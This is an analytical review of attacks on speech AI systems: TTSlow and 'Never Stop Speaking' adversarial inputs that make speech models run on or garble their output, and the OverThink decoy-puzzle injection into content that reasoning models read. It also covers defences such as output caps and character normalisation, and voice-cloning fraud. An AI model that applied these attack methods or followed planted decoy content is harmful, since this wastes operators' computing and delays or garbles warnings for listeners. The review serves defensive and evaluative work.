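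Gao and colleagues call the changes nearly imperceptible, which is fair for homoglyphs but less convincing for ordinary swaps, since their example turns "I have a puppy" into "I hate a puppy". For the speaker embedding, they give the step size and the number of steps but no value for *ε*, so it isn't clear how far the attack moved the voice. They also report no listening test of whether the result still sounded like the same person.

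### What the experiments found

The group took 100 utterances from each of three collections: LJ Speech, LibriSpeech and the recordings of Scottish women in a set of English dialects. They counted an attack as successful if the speech was at least 20% longer than the original. TTSlow's success rate averaged 90.39% over 18 combinations of model, collection and attack.

Their table gives lengths in "frames", but the numbers only make sense as samples of the sound wave. The average LJ Speech recording has a length of 105,976. At 16,000 samples per second, that is 6.6 seconds, a normal length for a sentence. If the units were 12.5 ms spectrogram frames, like those of Tacotron 2, the sentence would last 22 minutes. Every maximum in the table for SpeechT5's output is also a multiple of 512, which suggests that a program adds samples in fixed blocks. The table below converts the LJ Speech results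 for SpeechT5 to seconds, assuming that the model also produces 16,000 samples per second.

| Input to SpeechT5 | Average length | Change from the recording | Counted as successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Human recording) | 6.6 s | | |
| Random character changes | 8.7 s | +31% | 80% |
| TTSlow, text | 11.9 s | +79% | 98% |
| Random noise in the speaker embedding | 5.6 s | −15% | 0% |
| TTSlow, embedding, limit on each number | 20.5 s | +210% | 97% |
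| TTSlow, embedding, limit on overall distance | 26.5 s | +300% | 98% |

The attack on the speaker embedding works. Random noise has no such effect, so the attack exploits something specific in how SpeechT5 stops generating speech. Results on the other two collections were similar, with average increases of 223% and 313% for the strongest version of the attack.

The text attack is less impressive, because random character changes made without any knowledge of the model already count as successful 80% of the time on LJ Speech. This rate is high partly because of the low 20% threshold, which a 6.6-second sentence passes with less than 1.5 seconds of extra speech. The result also means that ordinary typing errors might lengthen SpeechT5's output. The survey by Gu and colleagues reports that TTSlow's altered text slows synthesis by up to five times, but only the attacks on the speaker embedding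 come close to that figure.

A length limit in the software probably capped the longest outputs. Both versions of the embedding attack reached the same maximum length on each dataset: 860,160 samples, or about 54 seconds, on LJ Speech and about 114 seconds on LibriSpeech. Two different attacks are unlikely to produce identical maxima twice by chance.

The speech was also badly garbled. Gao and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to transcribe one sentence under each attack and rate how understandable it was from 0 to 10. The normal version scored 9. With seven homoglyphs in the text it scored 3, and with the strongest change to the embedding it scored 2, ending in "chauffeur chauffeur chauffeur chauffeur" where the text had the name Schoeffer. They count the garbling as a further success for the attack, though it conflicts with their stated aim of changing the output as little as possible.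 For the bank and the fire alarm, the garbling may matter more than the delay, because a listener can wait a few seconds for a warning but can't act on one that makes no sense.

The evidence about delay is thin. The group measured computing time and energy on an NVIDIA A40 processor, and both rose clearly under attack. But they show these results only as graphs, and only for SpeechT5 on LJ Speech. For the strongest attack, the time axis ends at seven seconds, while the speech lasts 26.5 seconds on average, so SpeechT5 still generated the speech several times faster than it plays. A listener would wait a few extra seconds if the system finishes the whole recording before playing it, but if the system streams its speech, the first words could arrive as quickly as usual.

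### The VITS results in seconds

The results for VITS need more correction. The group compared each attack with a "clean" length, and these lengths are identical for SpeechT5 and VITS, down to the last sample. Two synthesisers would not match this exactly, so "clean" must refer to the human recordings. The reported increases therefore mix the effect of the attack with any difference in pace between the human reader and the synthetic voice.

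The sampling rate causes a second problem. For the attack on the speaker embedding, Gao and colleagues used a VITS model trained on VCTK, which contains recordings of 109 speakers. They don't give the model's sampling rate, but such models commonly produce 22,050 samples per second. If this one does, a synthetic sentence as long as the human recording has 38% more samples. The table would then show a 38% increase where there was none, and the attack would count as successful.

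The next table recalculates the averages on that assumption, which is an interpretation of the published numbers. The recalculated averages would be wrong if the group converted all the audio to one rate before counting.

| Collection and limit on the change | Reported increase | Recording → attacked speech | Increase in seconds | Counted as successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LJ Speech, overall distance | 64% | 6.6 → 7.9 s | 19% | 100% |
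| LJ Speech, each number | 185% | 6.6 → 13.7 s | 107% | 100% |
| LibriSpeech, overall distance | 55% | 6.7 → 7.5 s | 12% | 88% |
| LibriSpeech, each number | 146% | 6.7 → 12.0 s | 79% | 98% |
| English dialects, overall distance | 41% | 6.4 → 6.5 s | 2% | 68% |
| English dialects, each number | 125% | 6.4 → 10.4 s | 63% | 92% |

On this reading, the attack barely lengthens the speech when the overall distance is limited. The average increase in the first row is below the 20% threshold, even though every attempt counted as successful. The attack still works when each number is limited instead, but its effect is about half what the paper reports.

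A fairer test would compare the length of the attacked speech with that of the same model's speech without an attack. The paper doesn't report that, and the closest substitute is the model's output with random noise in the speaker embedding. This comparison doesn't depend on the sampling rate, because the same model produced both outputs. On LJ Speech, the two versions of the attack made VITS's output 1.2 and 2.2 times as long as its output with random noise. For SpeechT5, the strongest attack made the output 4.7 times as long, more than the reported fourfold increase, because SpeechT5's normal speech seems to be faster than the human reader's. So the table probably understates the attack's effect on SpeechT5 and overstates its effect on VITS.

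Even this comparison is uncertain for VITS on the other two collections. The longest sentence is about 3.5 times the average in the human recordings from LibriSpeech but only 1.3 times in the VITS output with random noise, so the two rows may not cover the same sentences.

None of this affects the text attack on VITS, for which the group used a different model, MMS-TTS. The attack made the speech 31 to 58% longer, and 59 to 95% of attempts counted as successful. Random character changes succeeded only 8 to 10% of the time, so the optimisation did make a difference here.

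For VITS, though, longer speech may not take longer to generate. Ren and colleagues measured another parallel model and found that computing time barely changed with length. Gao and colleagues show that an attacker can make VITS produce longer speech, but they give no computing times for it, so their results don't show whether the listener would have to wait.

### Making a conversational model run on

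An attacker can target a speech language model differently, through its input, which comes from whoever is speaking to it. In *Never Stop Speaking*, Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used white-box access to add faint noise to recorded questions so that the model would keep generating its answer. A detector first finds the parts of the recording that contain speech, and the attack adds noise only there, since people would notice it more easily in the pauses. If the samples range from −1 to 1, as is usual, the noise changes each one by at most a ten-thousandth of full volume.

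The program adjusts the noise up to 200 times to reduce a sum of four losses:

*L* = *L*_eos + *L*_len + *L*_topk + *L*_sem

The first, *L*_eos, is a weighted average of the stop signal's raw scores. The model gives every possible token a raw score at each step, and a higher score makes the token more likely. Steps where the stop signal's score is zero or negative get no weight, because the group considers a stop there almost impossible. For the other steps, the weight grows from about 4 at the start of the answer to about 218 at the end, where the model is more likely to stop.

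The second, *L*_len, penalises short answers. As with TTSlow, the length itself has no useful slope, so the group estimates an expected length from the probability *p* of stopping at each step:

E[length] = sum over *t* from 1 to *N* of *t* · *p*_*t* · (1 − *p*_1)(1 − *p*_2) … (1 − *p*_(*t*−1))

To stop at step 3, for instance, the model must continue at steps 1 and 2 and then stop. The formula multiplies the probability of that sequence by 3, does the same for every other possible stopping point using its own step number, and adds up the results to get the expected length. *L*_len is the squared difference between the expected length and the maximum, divided by the maximum.

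As printed, the formula leaves out the case the attacker wants most, in which the model never stops and runs to the limit. With a limit of three steps and a 10% chance of stopping at each, the formula gives 0.1 + 0.18 + 0.243 = 0.523 steps, even though the answer must last at least one. There is a 72.9% chance that the model never stops, and including it adds 3 × 0.729 = 2.187 steps, for a correct total of 2.71. Because of this omission, the estimate shrinks towards zero as stopping becomes very unlikely, and the loss then works against the attack. The two losses also convert scores to probabilities differently, with a score of zero meaning almost no chance of stopping in *L*_eos but a 50% chance in *L*_len. The group's code may differ from the printed formulas, but the attack works either way because *L*_eos produces most of the effect.

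The other two losses keep the answer coherent. *L*_topk raises the scores of the three most likely tokens, which makes the stop signal less likely to be chosen. *L*_sem penalises differences between the speech encoder's representations of the original and altered recordings, so that the model still responds to the original question.

Cheng and colleagues tested the attack on 100 recordings from each of two speech collections. They capped answers at 1,024 tokens because of limited computing resources, and counted an attack as successful only if the answer reached the cap. This is much stricter than the 20% threshold in TTSlow. The table gives the average answer length and success rate for two models.

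| Input | LFM2.5-Audio | Fun-Audio-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 198 tokens, 0% | 214 tokens, 0% |
| Random noise | 206 tokens, 0% | 211 tokens, 0% |
| ExtendAttack, a method made for text | 496 tokens, 29% | 608 tokens, 48% |
| Crabs, a method made for text | 546 tokens, 34% | 594 tokens, 36% |
| Simple suppression of the stop signal | 857 tokens, 79% | 870 tokens, 77% |
| All four losses | 942 tokens, 87% | 920 tokens, 84% |

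The full attack made answers more than four times as long. The most it could have achieved was a factor of about five, because normal answers were about 200 tokens long and the cap was 1,024. A third model, Qwen2-Audio, which takes in sound but replies in text, gave much the same result. The attack also worked when the models always chose the most likely token instead of picking at random from the top few.

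Simple suppression of the stop signal came within eight percentage points of the full method. The group's own test of each part also shows that suppressing the stop signal accounts for most of the attack's success. When they removed the weighted stop-signal loss, the success rate fell from 84% to 12% and the average answer from 950 tokens to 289. Removing any one of the other three parts lowered the success rate by at most five percentage points. Without *L*_sem, the attack worked almost as well, but the quality of the answers fell from 4.75 to 3.92 out of 5.

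ChatGPT gave those quality scores based only on the text of the answers, so they don't measure how the speech sounded. Altered questions produced fragments of speech separated by long silences, though the words stayed largely the same. This is closer to late speech than anything in TTSlow, where the models repeated or garbled their words. A driver who received directions this way might hear them too late to make the correct turn.

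It is hard to see how an attacker would do that to someone else, however. The program fits the noise to one recording, which the attacker must have beforehand. The most natural attacker is a caller who plays a prepared file to a voice agent, and that caller is the one who hears the silences. Other people would suffer only if the extra work slowed a server they share with the caller. The attacker would also need the weights of the model that the service uses, or of one similar enough for the attack to transfer. The attack rarely transferred between the models in the study.

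It is hard to judge the harm to a server from these measurements. On LFM2.5-Audio, peak memory rose from 8.89 to 10.78 GB, on hardware with about 48 GB. Most of a model's memory normally holds its weights, which take up the same space however long the answer is. For Fun-Audio-Chat, the increase was either 8% or 27%, depending on whether the normal figure is 20.26 GB, as in the paper's table, or 17.26 GB, as in its text. Cheng and colleagues report no response times. Generating more than four times as many tokens should take roughly four times as long, but it is unknown whether anyone would have waited longer for the first word.

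The weak results of the two text methods, which the group treats as evidence that speech needs attacks of its own, may be the more worrying ones. Crabs was designed to work without access to the model's internals. It builds a request with so many parts that a full answer is very long, and the group turned such requests into speech. A request that works about a third of the time and that anyone could read out over the phone may be more useful to an attacker than a noise that works 87% of the time but requires the model's weights. It is also harder to tell apart from a demanding customer's request, because the model is arguably doing what it was asked to do.

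Text attacks also apply directly to voice agents that chain separate models, because an ordinary language model writes their replies. Gu and colleagues describe OverThink, in which an attacker plants decoy puzzles in public content that a reasoning model may read while answering a question. The model works through the puzzles and still gives a normal, correct answer, but uses up to 46 times as much reasoning. A voice agent that looked up such a page would do this extra work before it began to speak, so streaming would not hide the delay. An innocent caller would be left waiting, and the attacker would need neither the model's weights nor access to the call. OverThink's results come from text applications, so the delay for callers has yet to be measured.

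## The view that endless speech is an engineering fault with ordinary remedies

Speech synthesis models were already repeating words, skipping words and failing to stop before anyone published an attack to cause these faults. On this view, TTSlow is a new way to trigger an old bug, and developers can handle it like other bugs, by making models more reliable and limiting the damage when they fail. The view comes from software defaults, developers' advice to each other, and papers on reliable synthesis that don't discuss attackers.

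### Runaway speech without an attacker

In an undated Mozilla forum post, *While make inference was always 58 seconds*, a developer asks why a very short sentence produces 58 seconds of audio. Another user explains that the decoder can't detect the end of the sentence, so it runs until it reaches its limit of 1,280,000 steps. The steps are probably audio samples, since 1,280,000 samples at the common rate of 22,050 per second last almost exactly 58 seconds. The second user suggests adding a full stop to the sentence or lowering the limit.

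Tacotron 2's single stop failure in 100 test sentences was the same kind of fault. Newer autoregressive models that predict compressed sound symbols have similar problems, which Peng and colleagues list as skipped, added and repeated words and unnaturally long silences. To compare models, they ran a speech recogniser on the output and counted the words that differed from the text. On LibriSpeech sentences, five earlier autoregressive models had word error rates between 2.7% and 7.7%, compared with 2.2% for human recordings. These rates include the recogniser's own mistakes and count a mispronounced word the same as a repeated one, so they don't show how often a model fails to stop.

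TTSlow's own control test also supports this view. Random character changes alone were usually enough to lengthen SpeechT5's output on LJ Speech, so the model has a reliability problem even when nobody is attacking it.

### Keeping the model's place in the text

People reading aloud go through a sentence once, from left to right. An autoregressive model can draw on any part of the text at each step, so it may repeat a phrase, skip one, or fail to stop at the end. Monotonic alignment makes the model go through the text in order. Peng and colleagues report that developers encourage this by using a separate program to match the audio to the text, restricting which part of the text the model can use at each step, or adding a penalty during training.

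VoiceStar, their own model, also takes the requested length into account. Suppose the text has *S* phonemes and the user requests *T* audio tokens, at 50 tokens per second. When the model produces token *t*, its attention to phoneme *s* depends partly on the difference

*t*/*T* − *s*/*S*

Attention tends to be strongest where this difference is small. In a four-second sentence, *T* is 200, so at token 100 the model mostly attends to phonemes about halfway through the text.

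The group tested this on smaller versions of the model. The average gap between the requested and actual length fell from 1.812 seconds to 0.009 seconds, less than the duration of one token. Part of the original gap was ordinary variation in pace, because the earlier version was not given the requested length. Controlling the length barely changed the word error rate, which went from 8.8% to 8.5%. Later changes to the training reduced it to 5.7%.

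Tests on longer speech show this more clearly. F5-TTS and MaskGCT are parallel models that also let the user fix the length. All three models in the table were trained on at most 30 seconds of speech at a time.

| Length | Human recording | F5-TTS | MaskGCT | VoiceStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 s | 3.8% | 5.3% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| 30–40 s | 3.1% | 34.2% | 13.8% | 7.3% |
| 40–50 s | 2.5% | 52.4% | 82.3% | 11.9% |

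The figures are word error rates. When Peng and colleagues listened to bad samples from F5-TTS and MaskGCT, they heard good copies of the voice that degenerated into unintelligible speech or random words.

These results are averages over ordinary text, but an attacker looks for the worst case. The engineering case is stronger for limits that a separate program enforces, because those limits apply whatever the model does.

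### A cap that grows with the text

The software that runs SpeechT5 already has such a limit. Hugging Face's documentation for the model, which Ao and colleagues designed, lists a setting called maxlenratio, with a default of 20, that determines the maximum output length. OpenVINO, another toolkit for running models, defines its setting of the same name as the maximum ratio of output length to text length. The documentation doesn't give the units, but TTSlow's results point to 20 spectrogram frames per input token, where a token is roughly one character:

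- One frame covers 16 ms, or 256 samples at 16,000 samples per second.
- Twenty frames are 5,120 samples, or 0.32 seconds.
- A sentence of 168 tokens can therefore produce at most 168 × 5,120 = 860,160 samples, or 53.8 seconds.

This is exactly the longest output that Gao and colleagues report for SpeechT5 on LJ Speech. The longest outputs under the embedding attacks on the other two collections are also multiples of 5,120 and correspond to 355, 145 and 151 tokens. SpeechT5 adds two frames at a time, so only one length in ten is a multiple of 5,120. The probability that four different maxima would all be multiples by chance is about 1 in 10,000, so the attacks almost certainly reached the default cap.

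LJ Speech recordings average 100 characters and 6.57 seconds, or 0.066 seconds per character, so the default cap allows nearly five times the normal length. A cap of 0.13 seconds per character would hold any attack to about twice the normal length. The next table applies this stricter cap to the 139-character sentence whose recordings Gao and colleagues asked Gemini to transcribe and score from 0 to 10. Gemini scored the full recordings, before any cut.

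| Version | Full length | Length under stricter cap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recording | 9.6 s | 9.6 s | 9 |
| Random character changes | 11.6 s | 11.6 s | 6 |
| TTSlow, text | 18.7 s | 18.1 s | 3 |
| TTSlow, embedding, limit on each number | 30.4 s | 18.1 s | 5 |
| TTSlow, embedding, limit on overall distance | 36.4 s | 18.1 s | 2 |

The stricter cap takes almost no computing time, but it can cut off legitimate speech. "£1,250,000" has ten characters, which would allow 1.3 seconds, but "one million two hundred and fifty thousand pounds" takes about three. The program should count characters after spelling out the numbers. Very short replies also need a fixed allowance added to the cap. A Chinese character usually stands for a whole syllable, so Chinese needs a higher limit per character than English. A language learner who asks for speech at half speed would lose the end of the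 sentence unless the cap rose to match.

An operator could also base the cap on the chosen speaker's pace. Peng and colleagues estimate length by multiplying the seconds per character in a reference recording by the number of characters in the new text. They warn that the estimate might be only 35 seconds for a passage that should last 40 to 50. A cap would therefore need room for error. At a cloning service, an attacker could raise the cap by uploading very slow speech.

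A cap only works if the operator sets the right option. JackismyShephard points out in a Hugging Face discussion, *speecht5_tts model config contains unused and non-default parameter "max_length"*, that SpeechT5's configuration also has a max_length setting, which speech synthesis ignores. An operator who lowered it would have no extra protection. OFASys, another toolkit, has a default limit of 6,000 steps regardless of text length. If each step produced one 12.5 ms frame, as in Tacotron 2, a single word could run for 75 seconds.

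With parallel models such as VITS, a program can avoid cutting the sentence off by shrinking the planned durations in proportion until the total fits, though the speech may sound rushed.

The output of speech language models is harder to cap, because nobody knows in advance how long a good answer should be. A fixed limit has to leave room for the longest legitimate answer, so an attacker can stretch a short answer up to that limit. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, attacked answers ran to about 1,000 tokens instead of 200.

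### Cleaning the text and restricting the voices

A program can also remove some attacks before they reach the model. SpeechT5's vocabulary has only 81 entries, and its software replaces any character outside it with a single "unknown" token. A Cyrillic "а" looks like a Latin "a" to a reader, but the model may receive only the "unknown" token. This may be why random changes, which included look-alikes, caused so much trouble.

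Normalisation converts look-alike characters back to ordinary letters. In the sentence from the table, TTSlow's text attack consisted of seven look-alikes, so converting them would restore the original sentence and remove the attack. This requires a list of look-alikes and the letters they resemble, because standard Unicode normalisation leaves a Cyrillic "а" unchanged. SpeechT5's normalisation option, which is off by default, only spells out numbers.

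Converting characters takes little computation, but it can damage text in other languages. The Russian word for litter, "сор", looks like "cop" but sounds like "sor". A multilingual service could convert only words that mix alphabets, but an attacker could then write a whole word in look-alikes. An English-only service can convert everything, as long as it leaves the accents in names such as Zoë. Conversion also does not correct ordinary letter swaps, such as "hate" for "have", which a spelling checker would miss because both are real words.

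The simplest remedy for attacks on the speaker embedding is to accept only registered voices. SpeechT5 takes the embedding as a list of 512 numbers, which don't have to come from a real voice. The example in its documentation uses 512 zeros. If a service stores the embeddings itself and lets customers choose a voice by name, customers can't alter the numbers. This blocks TTSlow's strongest attack without slowing generation. But it rules out voice cloning, including for people who are losing their speech to illness and want a synthetic version of their own voice.

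A cloning service could instead accept recordings and compute the embeddings itself. An attacker would then need a recording that produces a harmful embedding, which is harder than the task Gao and colleagues tested. Recordings can still cause failures. When Peng and colleagues repeated the reference clip for F5-TTS until it reached the longest duration used in training, the word error rate rose from 3.1% to 75.4%. F5-TTS fixes its output length in advance, so a cap on output length would not have caught this. A service could limit upload length and reject repeated audio, but customers with unusual recordings might have to record again.

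### Stopping speech that has gone wrong

A program can also monitor the sound as the model generates it. It can detect silence from the energy in each frame, and repetition by finding frames or tokens that closely match an earlier sequence. It can then stop the speech or try again. The SpeechT5 documentation fixes the random seed to make its example repeatable, which implies that a second attempt can come out differently. Retrying may therefore be enough to fix an accidental failure. An attack that suppresses the stop signal may well work again on the retry, though Gao and colleagues did not test this.

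Some speech is meant to contain repetition or silence. An evacuation message may repeat "leave the building", a phone number may have four zeros in a row, and a meditation app needs long pauses. So a detector should compare the speech with the text and flag only repetitions that the text doesn't contain. The most thorough check is to run speech recognition on each finished sentence and compare the result with the text. In the Salesforce agent that Qiu and colleagues built, recognition took a median of 337 ms. The listener would also have to wait for the whole sentence before hearing any of it, which gives up much of the benefit of streaming. If the audio plays before the check finishes, the listener hears the first mistake before the program can react. Recognisers also make more mistakes with names, so a strict check could block a correct sentence because it contains an unusual surname.

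Timeouts, which limit the computing time for each request, are a poor substitute for a cap. On the graphics processor Gao and colleagues used, even the strongest attack on SpeechT5 took only about seven seconds, so a ten-second timeout would not have stopped it. On a busy server, an ordinary sentence might take longer than ten seconds, and the timeout would cut off legitimate users. Timeouts are still useful against faults that nobody anticipated, such as a stage that hangs without producing any sound.

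Timeouts are also part of standard security advice. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, includes "unbounded consumption" in its list of risks for applications that use language models. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers attacks that slow a service down or run up its bill, and its references include the sponge examples paper. The advice is for language models, but much of it applies to speech:

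- Limits on input size stop huge requests but not TTSlow, which keeps the text at its original length.
- Rate limits restrict how often one customer can send a costly request.
- Limits on the resources one request can use come closest to an output cap, which OWASP doesn't name outright.
- Monitoring can reveal a customer whose requests consistently produce far more audio than their text should need.
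- Graceful degradation keeps part of a service working when the rest fails.

OWASP's list supports the view that developers already know how to handle this kind of fault. But it also weakens the distinction between engineering faults and security problems, because OWASP treats excessive computation as a vulnerability and recommends ordinary engineering measures against it.

### A short failure is still a failure

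A cap limits the length of the speech but doesn't correct its content. The stricter cap would cut only 0.6 seconds from the text attack in the table, so the listener would still hear nearly all of a sentence that scored 3 out of 10. For the embedding attack with a limit on each number, Gemini's transcript contains the whole sentence, with one phrase repeated, before the speech runs on, so a cut at 18.1 seconds might remove mostly the excess. For the embedding attack with a limit on overall distance, the transcript begins "This bell" and never includes the message, so a cut would save time but wouldn't help the listener.

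That is a serious objection for alarms and warnings, where garbling can matter more than delay. For alarms with fixed wording, the simple solution is to record the message once, check it and play the file. A bank can't do this for a fraud warning that names the merchant. If the generated speech fails a check, the bank could play a recorded message asking the customer to open the app. This would be graceful degradation in OWASP's sense, but a fraudster who chose the merchant's name to break the speech would still have kept that name out of the spoken warning.

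The engineering view is therefore convincing on delay in ordinary speech synthesis, where the text is known and a simple count can limit the output. It is less convincing on garbled speech, because nothing as simple as a count can detect it and the more reliable check makes the listener wait.

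## The view that the main danger is synthesis that works as intended

Police forces, consumer agencies and fraud researchers worry more about speech systems that work as intended for the wrong person than about systems that fail because of a latency attack or an ordinary bug. A fraudster who imitates someone's daughter wants clear, prompt speech of the right length. Defences against malfunctions would not stop this fraud, because the system is working correctly. An output cap would not block a ten-second plea for money, and comparing a recogniser's transcript with the input text would reveal no errors.

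Another argument for this view is that impersonators already take people's money, whereas Gao's and Haque's groups described hypothetical late warnings. It is harder to establish how much of this loss is due to synthetic voices.

### How a few seconds of speech can be enough

A cloning program doesn't learn each new voice from scratch. Its developers have already trained it on many speakers, so it has learned how voices differ, and a short clip is enough to place a new voice among them. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-VC*, describe a system that does this in order to convert one voice into another. A large pretrained model turns the clip into a series of lists of numbers, *h*_1 to *h*_*L*, each describing a brief moment of sound. The system then combines them into a single speaker embedding:

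*c* = *α*_1 · *h*_1 + *α*_2 · *h*_2 + … + *α*_*L* · *h*_*L*

The weights *α* add up to 1. During training, the system learns to give more weight to the moments that best distinguish one speaker from another, so a pause should count for little. The embedding *c* is the same size however long the clip is. The group trained the system with reference clips only two seconds long.

Fraudsters can also fine-tune a model, that is, train it further on recordings of one person. This takes minutes of audio and hours of computing, but it adapts the whole model to that voice. Published estimates of how much audio an attacker needs range from three seconds to ten minutes, partly because they refer to different methods.

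### Typing a script or speaking through a converter

To hold a conversation in a cloned voice, a fraudster could type each reply into a speech synthesiser. The synthesiser is fast enough. Torgashov, Henter and Skantze (2025), in *VoXtream*, report a delay of 102 ms on a graphics processor before their model starts to speak. But typing a ten-word answer at 40 words per minute takes 15 seconds. VoXtream can start speaking once the first word is typed, but at a normal speaking rate it would soon run out of text.

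Live voice conversion requires no typing. The fraudster talks into a microphone and the victim hears the same words in another voice. In Zero-VC, an encoder turns each 20 ms of the fraudster's speech into numbers that describe the words and intonation. A decoder combines these with the embedding *c* and produces 20 ms of speech in the target's voice.

The hard part is keeping the fraudster's own voice out of the encoder's output. Li and colleagues did this with a speaker anonymiser, a privacy tool that replaces the voice in a recording with an invented one but keeps the words and timing. During training, the encoder received only the anonymised version while the decoder had to reproduce the original, so the decoder had to learn to take the voice from the reference clip. The finished system doesn't need the anonymiser. On a scale where 1 means an identical voice, its speech scored 0.52 for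 similarity to the target and 0.17 for similarity to the original speaker. A speech recogniser got about 4% of the words wrong.

A converter has to collect a slice of sound before it can process it, and some converters also wait for a little of what comes next, which helps them estimate pitch. *RT-VC* (2025) gives the total delay as

*L* = *t*_lookahead + *t*_chunk + *t*_processing = 32 + 15 + 14.4 = 61.4 ms

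The table compares this with Zero-VC and *MeanVC* (2025), another research system.

| Converter | Reported delay | What the figure includes | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-VC | 20 ms | One slice of sound, no computing time | Intel server CPU |
| RT-VC | 61.4 ms | Look-ahead, slice and computing | Apple M3 CPU |
| MeanVC | 211.5 ms | Slice of 160 ms and computing | One core of an AMD server CPU |

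Zero-VC's real-time factor of 0.063 implies a little over 1 ms of computing per slice, so its full delay should still be short. The figures all exclude delay from the phone network. All three systems can run without a graphics processor.

These delays are well under the limits that developers cite for comfortable conversation. They are also shorter than a typical voice agent's delay, which includes the time it takes to work out an answer. A person using a voice converter can start answering as quickly as usual, and the listener hears the answer a fraction of a second later. So although a slow reply may reveal a voice agent, listeners can't rely on delay to detect a human impostor with a cloned voice.

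### Live cloning on calls

In *Realtime AI-Supported Voice Conversion (Deepfake) and its applications on Vishing*, Alobera, López and Lasa describe live voice conversion in security tests by their employer, NCC Group. Vishing is voice phishing, in which a caller tricks someone into handing over money or information. The researchers collected public recordings of a senior employee, removed background noise and other voices, and fine-tuned an existing model. They say as little as five minutes of audio is enough. A laptop with a modest NVIDIA RTX A1000 graphics processor could handle the whole process in a proof of concept, including training the model in a few hours. The caller spoke through the model while other software made the call appear to come from the impersonated person's number.

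NCC Group has used the method against organisations that hired it to test their security. According to Alobera and colleagues, its callers obtained confidential information and persuaded staff to reset passwords and change email addresses. This is better evidence than a listening test, because the employees took real actions. But NCC Group doesn't give the number of calls, the success rate or the delay. The calls also involved a familiar caller ID, a prepared story and a specialist in deception, so the tests don't show how much the cloned voice contributed. NCC Group also has a commercial interest, since it sells such tests.

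The security firm JUMPSEC is more open about its failures in *Project Havoc* (2026), in which staff impersonated their own executives on internal video calls with a cloned voice and face. They used free software, a gaming laptop, about ten minutes of audio and a few photographs. Some colleagues believed the impostor and agreed to do what they were asked. Those who had worked closely with the executive for more than a year were not fooled, because the personality and mannerisms were wrong. JUMPSEC also found that impostors struggled to match the executive's intonation because they couldn't hear the converted voice as they spoke.

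The result suggests that live cloning is more dangerous in a large company than in a close family, because an employee may know the finance director's voice only from presentations. A short, panicked call may still fool a relative, because it leaves little time to notice anything odd.

An attacker can also interfere with a call between two real people. Biometric Update describes a 2024 demonstration by IBM's X-Force security team, which placed software between the speakers. The software transcribed the conversation, detected certain words and replaced them in a cloned voice, for instance to swap a real bank account number for another. Three seconds of audio was enough to clone a voice. Knowing the other person well would be less protection here, because nearly everything the listener hears comes from that person. The attacker first has to get into the call, through malware or a compromised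 internet phone service.

These demonstrations don't show how often criminals do the same. In TechNewsWorld's *Researchers Mount Vishing Attacks With Real-Time Voice Cloning*, Alex Quilici, who runs a call management company, says deepfake calls impersonating chief executives are becoming more common but are "certainly not widespread". He says text messages that impersonate executives were widespread, because they are easy to send and seem to work. *Here's how deepfake vishing attacks work* quotes the security company Group-IB, which also described live deepfake phone fraud as limited. Both assessments are from 2025, so they may be out of date.

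### What the FBI's loss figures include

The most detailed official figures are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025, 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. These accounted for 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses. People aged 60 or over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but lost 39% of the money, an average of about $112,000 each.

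The $893 million covers any use of AI, including fake profiles and chat messages, though news reports often mention voice cloning alongside it. The FBI gives no total for cloned voices. The table shows the categories in which the FBI says they play a role.

| Type of fraud | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of this type | How the FBI says criminals use synthetic or disguised voices |
|---|---|---|---|
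| Investment | $632.0m | 7.3% | Imitations of celebrities and executives, alongside AI-written chat |
| Business email compromise | $30.3m | 1.0% | Requests for payment, alongside AI-written emails |
| Confidence and romance | $19.0m | 2.0% | Calls from "relatives" in distress, alongside fake profiles and scripts |
| Employment | $12.6m | 3.5% | Disguised voices in online job interviews |

The FBI's closest figure for voice cloning is "over $5 million" in losses to distress scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. This is about 0.6% of AI-related losses, and it is unclear from the wording whether all of those calls used a cloned voice. Even if cloned voices caused every loss in the last three rows, the total would be $62 million, or 7% of AI-related losses. Most AI-related losses came from investment fraud, where victims may have encountered a fake voice, a fake video,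 a chatbot or all three.

The true losses could be much higher. A victim who never realises that a voice was synthetic won't mention AI, and many victims don't report the crime at all. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the FBI acknowledges that its AI figures may be too low. It also argues that the gap between $632 million in AI-related investment losses and more than $8 billion in all investment losses shows that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. But the gap is equally consistent with most of those frauds not using AI. Some victims may also blame AI for a call made by a human. The FBI didn't record AI as a separate category in 2023 or 2024, so the figures can't show a trend.

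The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million after its finance staff joined a video call in which the other participants were deepfakes, according to JUMPSEC. That single loss is nearly as much as US businesses reported losing to AI-related email compromise in all of 2025. Arup's staff saw fake faces as well as hearing fake voices, so the loss can't be attributed to voice cloning alone.

### Machines that make the calls

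A fraudster with a voice converter can talk to only one person at a time, but voice agents remove that limit. *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to these agents. Each of 4,100 US adults heard a recording or read a transcript of one call. The researchers compared human callers with AI voices from six systems, including ElevenLabs, Google's Gemini and Sesame. The five scams involved a credit card problem, a Gmail account problem, a donation request, a police call about a grandmother, and a sister in distress.

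Overall, 16.5% of participants said they would comply or were unsure. The highest rate was 36.1%, for the scenario of a sister in distress, which used a voice cloned with ElevenLabs. These figures measure stated intentions, and people may behave differently when a caller answers their objections and hurries them, or when they have to make a real payment.

The 36.1% figure is also limited evidence about cloning, because many participants heard the same recording, which can't have been the voice of each person's own sister. A request for a donation in an ordinary human voice reached 32.6%. The experiment had 37 versions, with about 111 people in each if the groups were equal, so each figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The best predictor of compliance was how persuasive people found the caller, whether or not they thought it was human, so the caller's story may matter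 more than how realistic the voice is.

Participants identified 70% of the AI voices as AI, but they recognised only 24 to 46% of the human voices as human. Their average accuracy across the two kinds was 47 to 58%, close to guessing. They seem to have become suspicious of everyone. That is sensible when a stranger asks for money, but it doesn't help when a real relative calls. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) reports even lower accuracy, 37.5%, but with only 22 participants.

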